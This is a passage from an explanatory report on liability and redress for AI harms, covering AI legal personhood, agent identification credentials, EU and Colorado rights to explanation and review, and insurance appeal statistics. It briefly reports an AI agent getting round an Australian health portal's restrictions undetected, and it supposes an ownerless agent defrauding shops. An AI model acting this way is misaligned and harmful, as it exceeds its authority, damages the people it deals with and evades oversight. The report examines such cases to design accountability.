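The program would then control a legal person without being one. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept the last step, since a company with no members normally has to close. Even if Bayern is right, the company would need somebody to file its papers and receive legal documents, so a victim would have somewhere to start a claim.

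Several American states have tried to rule out legal personhood for AI. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to AI, animals and features of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and Utah barred its government bodies from recognising AI as a person in 2024. These laws keep a developer from arguing that victims should sue its agent instead. But they do not make anyone liable in the agent's place, so they would not help the victim of the dead man's agent. They may not affect Bayern's scheme, because the legal person in it is a company.

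### What an AI's own money would pay for

Whether personality helps victims depends mostly on what the AI system owns. Suppose an agent with $20,000 in its account defrauds 40 shops of $5,000 each, causing $200,000 of losses in total. The shops would recover the following under different rules, ignoring legal costs:

| Rule | Each shop receives |
|---|---|
| The agent is a legal person and its owner is protected | $500 |
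| The agent is a legal person and its owner is liable too | $5,000, if the owner can pay |
| The agent is not a person and its owner is liable | $5,000, if the owner can pay |
| Nobody can find an owner, but a court can seize the agent's money | $500 |
| The agent has $200,000 of insurance that covers fraud, whoever is liable | $5,000 |

Making an AI agent a legal person leaves victims worse off if it protects the owner from liability. If the owner remains liable, it adds nothing for victims, because the money in the agent's account came from the owner. The insurance pays the same whether or not the agent is a legal person.

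The table also assumes that the agent has $20,000. The person who sets it up decides how much to give it, and someone who expects it to cause harm would give it very little. Lawmakers could require a minimum, as some countries do for companies, but authorities would then need to find the agents that held less. If they could do that, they could usually find the owners too.

Fines might not make an AI agent behave better. A company that pays a large fine may dismiss the managers responsible, which gives other managers a reason to be careful. Whether an agent would change its behaviour to avoid losing money depends on how people trained it. An identical copy of a fined agent could also carry on with a new account.

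The remaining case is an agent that really has no owner, where even $500 is better than nothing. But courts can take a thing's value without making it a legal person. In maritime law, a claimant can have a ship arrested and sold to pay for the damage it did, even if the shipowner never appears. American prosecutors bring cases directly against money or property that they believe came from crime. Courts can also act before they know who is behind a theft, as the High Court in London did in 2019 when it froze bitcoin paid as a ransom to unidentified hackers. Lawmakers could extend these methods to the accounts of ownerless agents without creating electronic persons.

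A ship, however, is valuable and much easier to seize, because it has to enter a port sooner or later. An agent may own nothing except digital currency, which a court can freeze only with the help of an exchange or someone who holds the passwords. Making the agent a legal person would not solve that problem, because the court still could not make it pay without access to the money.

### Tying each agent to a person

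If ownerless agents are the main reason for giving AI legal personality, the alternative is to stop agents from becoming ownerless. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving AI systems identifiers that the people and programs dealing with them can check. An identifier could record who is responsible for an agent and whether the agent has been involved in earlier incidents.

South and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, describe how this could work with the technology that already lets people log in to one website with an account from another. An agent would present three digital credentials:

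- one that identifies the person it acts for
- one that identifies the agent itself
- one in which that person authorises the agent to do certain things, with limits on what and for how long

A shop's website could then check that the agent placing an order really acts for a particular customer and may spend up to $100. If something went wrong, the record would show whose agent it was and whether it had exceeded its authority. A court needs roughly this evidence to decide whether to hold the user responsible for giving the agent too much freedom, or the provider because its agent ignored its limits. Identifying agents this way would also partly carry out the 2022 British proposal to name a legal person for each AI system before anything goes wrong.

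The Medicare case is less encouraging. If the agent had identified itself, the portal's logs for June might have contained OpenAI's name, but that would have helped only if someone had read them. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the agency's systems did not detect the breach, and that Albanese said investigators would look into why. An agent that gets round a website's restrictions also cannot be relied on to identify itself first.

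Identification therefore resembles number plates on cars. Plates work well enough for ordinary accidents because the police stop cars without them, though they do not stop a bank robber from using a stolen car. For agents, websites would take on the police's role by refusing unidentified agents, and companies that rent out computing power could help by checking who their customers are. A website that enforced the rule strictly would also turn away some harmless agents, including those of unregistered researchers and hobbyists.

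If every agent carried its user's name, users would also lose some privacy, because a website could learn who was asking about a disease or a divorce. A register could reduce this risk by giving websites only a number and disclosing the name when a court orders it, much as a number plate does not display the driver's address. The register's operator would still hold a very sensitive record.

An identifier links an agent to a person at the time of registration, and the dead man's agent had an owner at first. A register would therefore have to require renewal, and computing companies would have to cut off an agent when its registration lapses or nobody takes it over. That would have ended the agent's trading within a year or so of his death. It would not have repaid the people the agent had already cheated, but it would have given them his name, so they could claim against his estate.

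## Complaints, reviews and compensation: rights and how they work in practice

Finding a responsible person is only the start of redress. The loan applicant knows which bank refused her, but she still has to find out that a machine scored her, discover the old debt in her record, persuade somebody to review the case, and recover what the refusal cost her. An applicant in the EU now has a legal right at nearly all of these steps, but most of these rights help her only if she uses them. In American health insurance, which has unusually good statistics on this, people rarely use their rights.

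### What makes a remedy effective

According to Chatham House, a British research institute, a remedy in human rights law consists of reparation for the victim, accountability for those responsible, and measures to prevent the harm from happening again.

The best-known standard for complaint procedures comes from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. They are not binding. They recommend that companies run their own complaint procedures, or take part in shared ones, and set eight criteria for them. For the loan applicant, these would mean roughly the following:

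| Criterion | What the applicant would need |
|---|---|
| Legitimate | She has reason to trust the people who handle her complaint |
| Accessible | She knows the procedure exists and can use it without a lawyer |
| Predictable | She knows the steps, the deadlines and the possible results |
| Equitable | She gets enough information and advice to argue on fair terms |
| Transparent | The bank keeps her informed and publishes how complaints turn out |
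| Compatible with rights | The result gives her what the law entitles her to |
| A source of learning | The bank uses her complaint to find and prevent similar errors |
| Based on dialogue | The bank asks people like her how the procedure should work |

These criteria are better for judging whether a complaints procedure is fair than whether it works. A bank could have a fair procedure that very few people use. It therefore also matters what share of the people harmed complain, and how many of those who complain get the decision changed.

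The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, put similar demands into a treaty, its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. Article 14 requires countries to provide accessible and effective remedies when AI systems lead to violations of human rights. People must be able to complain to an authority and get enough information to contest a decision. Article 15 requires procedural safeguards for people whose rights an AI system significantly affects. It also asks countries to ensure, where appropriate, that people know when they are dealing with a machine.

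The treaty's protection is more limited than this suggests, because Article 14 applies only as far as a country's other international obligations already require a remedy. The main duties cover public authorities and companies acting for them, while each country chooses how to deal with other companies. Someone wrongly refused a state benefit is therefore more likely to gain from the treaty than someone wrongly refused a bank loan. The EU, Britain and the United States were among the first to sign, in September 2024, but a signature alone does not bind them to these duties. The treaty takes effect only after five signatories, at least three of them Council of Europe members, have ratified it.

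### Which countries have rules on redress

Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026), in *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, looked for evidence of redress in 135 countries between November 2023 and September 2025. They counted non-binding strategies and guidelines as well as laws, and looked separately for signs that the government had done anything in practice.

| Region | Countries with a law or policy on redress | Countries where the government has acted |
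|---|---|---|
| Europe | 78% | 50% |
| Middle East | 50% | 20% |
| Africa | 33% | 13% |
| Asia and Oceania | 30% | 30% |
| South and Central America | 21% | 0% |
| Caribbean | 13% | 0% |
| World, including the US and Canada | 43% | 24% |

Europe leads partly because the researchers counted EU laws such as the GDPR and the AI Act for each member state they assessed. Poorer countries can create such a right too. Kyrgyzstan's Digital Code of 2025, for example, lets people object to automated decisions and appeal to a regulator or a court.

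The figures measure what governments have written and started, so even a country that does well on both may have provided redress to very few people. The low figures are therefore more informative than the high ones. More than half of the countries lacked even a guideline on how someone harmed by AI could obtain a remedy. Adams and colleagues conclude that redress should not be "an afterthought", since it is where responsibility starts to matter to the people affected.

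### Finding out, and getting an explanation

Suppose the applicant lives in an EU country and the bank refused her this month. The GDPR requires companies to tell people about solely automated decisions, but the bank may say its clerk made this one. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) points to a newer law that avoids this argument, the EU's revised consumer credit directive. Article 18 of the directive covers automated checks of creditworthiness, and member states had to apply the directive from 20 November 2026.

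Under Article 18 of the directive, a lender that rejects a loan application must tell the applicant if it used automated processing to assess them. The applicant can then ask for an explanation, put their side and request a review. These rights apply if the assessment involved automated processing, even if a clerk clicked to confirm the decision. The directive covers ordinary consumer loans but not mortgages.

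People dealing with governments are often worse off. Adams and colleagues found that only 18% of countries require public bodies to disclose the algorithmic systems they use. In the other countries, a person who loses a benefit may never suspect that there was a score they could contest.

In February 2025, the CJEU clarified what counts as an explanation. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her credit standing as insufficient. When she asked the agency for her score, it gave her one that looked excellent. Langenbucher and Bauer, in *Explaining Credit Scores*, find this surprising, since the agency must have sent the operator something else. The agency said the details were trade secrets.

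The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), its press release on the judgment, sets out what such a company has to do:

1. It must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how.
2. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result.
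3. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because that would not be concise or intelligible.
4. If the company believes that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much she may see.

The judges reasoned from the purpose of the right. The GDPR lets people contest solely automated decisions, and nobody can contest a decision without knowing what it was based on. The ruling also rules out the defence SCHUFA used to withhold its factors and weights from OQ. A company can still keep secrets, but it can no longer decide for itself what counts as one.

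The second item on the list sounds like the most helpful one, but it has a weakness that Langenbucher and Bauer identify. There are many true statements about what would have changed a score, and the company chooses which to make. Suppose the bank refuses everybody who scores below 40. It could tell the applicant either of these things:

- If her record had not contained an unpaid debt of €3,000, she would have scored 58.
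- If she had earned €500 a month more, she would have scored 44.

Both explanations could be true, but only the first would lead her to the mistake, while the second would leave her thinking she was too poor for the loan. Without access to the model, an outsider could not easily tell that one explanation had been chosen over the other. Langenbucher and Bauer therefore want a neutral body, probably a public one, to examine the model and produce standard explanations.

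That seems a good idea, but the applicant is less helpless without it than they suggest. The company must also tell her which of her data it used, and the GDPR entitles her to a copy of the data. A list that included the €3,000 debt would be enough for her to spot the mistake, because she knows she has repaid it. They also complain that if the formula is withheld, experts cannot explain it to consumers. But the judgment does not forbid a company to share its formula, and a court that receives the secret material can appoint an expert, as the Austrian court did.

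The right the CJEU was interpreting applies to solely automated decisions. Article 86 of the AI Act goes further, because it covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output, even if a person was properly involved. The deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A bank would therefore have to say more than that it used a computer, though perhaps less than the CJEU requires. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right, and it does not entitle anyone to have a decision reviewed or reversed. It may also be of little use for now, because it applies only to high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the duties for those systems until December 2027.

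### Getting the decision changed

Once the applicant has found the debt, she can send the bank her proof of repayment and ask for a correction and a review. The bank must correct her data, but the review is less certain to help. The credit directive entitles her to a review by the lender, and the reviewer might be the same clerk, seeing only the same score. Her proof of repayment considerably improves her chances, since reviewers in experiments and at work did better when they had information the machine lacked.

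If the bank does not act, she can complain for free to the data protection authority, which can order it to obey the law. This route can be slow and can still end in court. OQ's regulator rejected her complaint. The Austrian phone customer won a final ruling that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law, but then had to go to another court to have it enforced. That court asked the CJEU what the company had to tell her. Few people would go so far over €10 a month, and a company can ignore those who don't with little risk.

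Article 85 of the AI Act also lets anyone who has reason to think that a company has broken the Act complain to the national authority that enforces it. The authority must take complaints into account in its surveillance work, but a complaint is not a lawsuit against the company, and the article does not promise the complainant a decision in their own case.

Even if she wins on every factual point, she may not get the loan. No law described here obliges a bank to lend, so usually the most she can demand is a new decision based on correct data. By the time she gets one, the flat or car she wanted may be gone.

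### Getting money

Article 82 of the GDPR gives her a right to compensation if a breach caused her damage, including distress. The CJEU held in 2023 that she must show damage as well as a breach, but that the damage does not have to reach any level of seriousness. The company avoids liability only if it proves that it was not in any way responsible, so she does not have to prove fault, which is the hardest part of a negligence claim. If the bank and the scoring company were both responsible for the damage, she can claim full compensation from either.

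Suppose she had asked for €10,000 over three years at 7% interest and, after the refusal, borrowed it elsewhere at 11%. Her monthly payment would be about €327 instead of about €309, which adds up to roughly €670 over the three years. To recover the difference, she has to show that the bank held inaccurate data and would otherwise have granted the loan.

The CJEU's idea that a company can explain a decision by saying how different data would have changed it helps her here, perhaps more than the judges intended. If she is told that she would have scored 58 without the debt, and the bank's cut-off is 40, she has nearly all the evidence of causation she needs. A company might therefore prefer to talk about her income instead of the debt.

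The sum is about what Jake Moffatt won from Air Canada, and his claim was worth pursuing only because the tribunal was cheap. Whether the applicant's claim is worth bringing depends less on the GDPR than on whether her country has a similarly cheap tribunal.

### The same refusal in Colorado

Colorado is a useful comparison because its legislature addressed these steps in one short statute. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which the governor signed in May, replaces a broader 2024 AI law that never took effect. It covers decisions made from 1 January 2027 about lending, jobs, housing, insurance, education, health care and public services, with various exemptions. A system falls under the act if its output has more than a trivial influence on such a decision, so a bank is not exempt merely because a clerk clicks to approve the result.

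If a bank in Denver refuses the applicant on 4 January, her path looks like this:

1. Before the decision, the bank must give notice that it uses such a system. A prominent notice near the online application form is sufficient.
2. By 3 February it must send her a plain description of the decision and of the system's role in it, with instructions for finding out more.
3. She can ask for her personal data and have factual errors corrected. The act does not require anyone to correct a score, but the old debt is a fact.
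4. She can ask for a "meaningful human review", which the bank must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable".
5. If the bank ignores her, she can tell the state's attorney general, who alone can enforce these rights.

The act's definition of a meaningful review is one of the best in any law, and more concrete than anything in the GDPR. The reviewer must be trained to review decisions, have the authority to override them, consider any relevant original evidence available, know the main factors behind the output, and not "default to the system output". These rules would require somebody to look at the applicant's receipt, and they address what went wrong at Cigna.

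The words about commercial reasonableness limit this right. A careful review of a €3,000 debt might cost a bank more than it would earn from the loan, so the bank could argue that the review is unreasonable. In that case, people with the smallest claims would lose the right first. The attorney general has to adopt rules clarifying this part of the act by 1 January, so the limit may be narrower than it looks.

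The act also treats trade secrets differently from the CJEU. A company may withhold them as long as it tells the consumer that it has done so, and no court or regulator has to review the material first.

Enforcement looks weak. The applicant cannot sue under the act. The attorney general must normally give a company 60 days to correct a violation before going to court, unless it was deliberate or repeated. Fines can reach $20,000 per violation, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026), but they do not compensate the applicant. The legislature gave the department of law $46,190 for this work in the first budget year, assuming it would need two-fifths of one full-time post to cover every lender, landlord, employer and public office subject to the act in a state of about six million people.

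She keeps her other rights. US federal law already lets people dispute errors in their credit reports and sue over some violations, so if the record of the old debt came from a credit agency, she may do better under those older rules.

The start date is not quite certain either. xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, sued in April over the earlier law, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that the case could delay the new one. In October, Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026) reported that enforcement was suspended. In late November, Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave 1 January as the date by which companies must comply.

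New rules in California start the same day. Zweifel-Keegan explains that, with some exceptions, a business there must either let people opt out of an automated decision or let them appeal to a person who can overturn it. This right is stronger than Colorado's but covers fewer systems. It applies only to businesses that are fairly large or handle a lot of personal data, and only if no human was properly involved. A clerk who sees only a score probably does not count as involved, because California expects reviewers to know how to interpret the output and to analyse it together with other relevant information.

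### How many people appeal

None of these rights has produced good statistics yet, so the best evidence comes from an older one. Americans whose health insurer refuses to pay can appeal to the insurer and then, for some kinds of claim, to an independent reviewer. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by an American health policy organisation, covers insurance that people bought through the federal website HealthCare.gov. The figures are for treatment by doctors and hospitals in the insurers' own networks:

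| Stage | Claims in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Insurers refused | About 85 million, or 19% of claims |
| Patients appealed to the insurer | At least 262,982, or about 3 in 1,000 refusals |
| The insurer confirmed its refusal | 165,863 |
| Patients went on to an independent reviewer | At least 5,881 |

KFF calculates that insurers upheld 66% of the refusals that patients appealed, so about a third of appeals succeeded. The totals in the table give a slightly higher success rate of 37%. Either way, appeals changed fewer than 100,000 refusals, or about one in 900.

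These numbers are not specific to AI, since insurers refuse claims in many ways. They also make patients seem more passive than they are, because many refusals concern duplicates, missing details or late paperwork, and a refused claim may later be paid when the doctor submits a new one. Lack of medical necessity made up only 5% of the reasons insurers gave. In KFF's 2023 survey, which may be a better guide to behaviour, one in ten insured adults who had had a problem with their insurance in the past year had made a formal appeal. That is far more than 3 in 1,000, but still a small minority.

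Part of the reason is that many people don't know they can appeal. Only 40% of people in the survey believed they had a right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, and only 34% of those with the marketplace insurance in the table did. Others presumably knew but were too ill or busy, or thought the sum too small.

Appeals succeed more often when they concern treatment that has not happened yet. In 2025 marketplace insurers refused an average of 18% of standard requests for advance approval and reversed 43% of the refusals that people appealed, according to *Prior authorizations are variable across ACA marketplace plans* (2026), which summarises another KFF analysis.

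Reversals on this scale show that insurers make many refusals they cannot defend when challenged, and probably not everyone who received such a refusal challenged it. But they do not show that a third or more of all refusals are mistaken, because people with a strong case, or a doctor willing to write a letter, are more likely to appeal.

Low appeal rates can also make errors profitable. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses 1,000 claims of $200 each, one patient in ten appeals, and every appeal succeeds. The insurer pays out $20,000 and keeps $180,000. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it, if a system that refuses too many claims appears to cost less than an accurate one and there are too few complaints to offset the savings.

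Since 2024 the EU's Digital Services Act has let users challenge an online platform's restrictions on their posts or accounts before a certified independent body. The user pays little or nothing, and the platform pays a fee even if it wins, unless the user acted in bad faith. According to the European Commission, these bodies handled more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in about half of those they closed.

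That is a higher success rate than American patients have against their own insurers, which is roughly what one would expect when the reviewer is independent of the company. But 1,800 disputes in six months is very few for services with hundreds of millions of European users, and the decisions do not bind the platforms. A similar system for banks would need to issue binding decisions to be of much use to loan applicants.

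AI may increase the number of appeals. KFF notes that AI tools can help patients and doctors to appeal, and they have cut the time needed to write a letter from an evening to a minute. If patients appealed 3% of refusals instead of 0.3%, insurers would face about 2.5 million appeals a year. Insurers would be unlikely to hire enough doctors to read them all and would be tempted to let AI decide the appeals too, which would remove the human review that appeals exist to provide.

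### The burden on the victim

All this supports a serious objection to individual rights, which is that they leave the injured person to find the error, although she has the least information and the company could find it more easily. Chatham House adds that the people most at risk are often those least able to complain, such as immigrants and people in the criminal justice system. It also observes that complaint procedures deal better with large harms to a few people than with small harms to many, which AI systems can easily cause.

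Such rights are still useful despite this objection. In the example, only the applicant knows that she has repaid the debt, so a system that never asked her would miss the best evidence. Without a right to contest the decision, she would have to rely entirely on the bank or a regulator to find the mistake. But individual rights should not be the only protection, and there are several ways to support them.

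Automatic reversal has the best record. An organisation that discovers an error finds and corrects every case with the same problem, whether or not the person complained. Australia's refunds to about 381,000 people and Michigan's review of its fraud findings both worked this way, though both governments acted only after years of complaints, lawsuits or public criticism. The GDPR already requires companies to take reasonable steps to correct inaccurate data, but it does not clearly oblige a bank that has corrected one record to reconsider its refusals of other people. A rule requiring this would help more people than a better complaint form, and would work best for errors with a common cause, such as repaid debts that stay in the data.

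Collective actions move the work from the victim to an organisation with lawyers. Their clearest success has been in stopping bad systems. Chatham House describes several cases:

- Teachers in Houston challenged a program that scored their performance and could cost them their jobs. After a judge found in 2017 that they had no meaningful way to check the scores, the school district settled and abandoned the program.
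- Finland's discrimination tribunal ruled in 2018 against a lender that had refused someone credit on the basis of statistics about other people, using criteria such as gender, first language, age and area of residence. It banned the method.
- A court in The Hague ordered the Dutch government in 2020 to stop using SyRI, a program that predicted who would commit benefit or tax fraud. The court also found it discriminatory, because the government used it only in so-called problem neighbourhoods.

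The Finnish case concerned one refused applicant, but the ban protected everyone who later applied to that lender. This suggests that a tribunal's power to prohibit a practice matters at least as much as the number of people who bring the case. Such victories are not always permanent. A British court ruled in 2020 that police in South Wales had used live face recognition unlawfully, but the force later brought it back for certain uses.

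Collective actions deliver money more slowly. About 125,000 of the roughly 450,000 people affected by the Robodebt scheme (28%) registered for the second settlement. That is far higher than the appeal rates in health insurance, but the first payments came about ten years after the scheme began. EU law lets approved consumer groups sue on behalf of many people, including for breaches of the GDPR and the AI Act. How far this helps the loan applicant depends on her country, since each member state decides whether victims must sign up or are included unless they opt out.

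An ombudsman investigates complaints for free and does not require the victim to make legal arguments. In Britain the applicant could go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, whose decision binds the bank if she accepts it. This route meets most of the UN criteria and suits a loss of €670 better than a court does. But an ombudsman still waits for somebody to complain, and judging by the 5,881 independent reviews in the American figures, few people may do so. An ombudsman also depends on honest answers, which the Australian ombudsman did not get when he investigated Robodebt.

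Compensation funds work best when the harm is large and the victims are easy to identify. Parents in the Dutch scheme faced long waits because their losses were hard to assess. A fund makes little sense for wrong loan refusals, because checking each claim could cost more than paying it.

### Learning from complaints

The last reply is to treat complaints as information about the system. Chatham House wants remedies to include a duty to improve a harmful system or stop using it, and the UN criteria include continuous learning. In practice the records are often too vague for this. In the American insurance data, the most common reason for refusing a claim was "Other", at 36%. KFF also reports that the federal government has not used the data to oversee insurers. Colorado's attorney general must report every year from 2028 on enforcement cases and on how often companies got time to correct violations.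 The act does not require figures on how many people requested a human review or how many decisions changed as a result, which would show whether the right works.

Relying on complaints alone would also leave most errors undetected. Suppose the bank refuses 50,000 people a year and 1,000 of them have a repaid debt wrongly on their record. If they complain as rarely as American patients appeal, the bank will hear from three of them, and each case will look like an isolated slip. If they complain at the rate in KFF's survey, it will hear from 100, and an attentive manager should notice the pattern.

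A random check could find errors that nobody has complained about. If staff picked 500 refusals a year and rang the lenders to confirm the debts, they should find about ten people with this error. At ten minutes a file, the check would take one clerk about 83 hours, or two weeks. The bank would then know the cause, and could search the other 49,500 files for it and write to the people it had wrongly refused.
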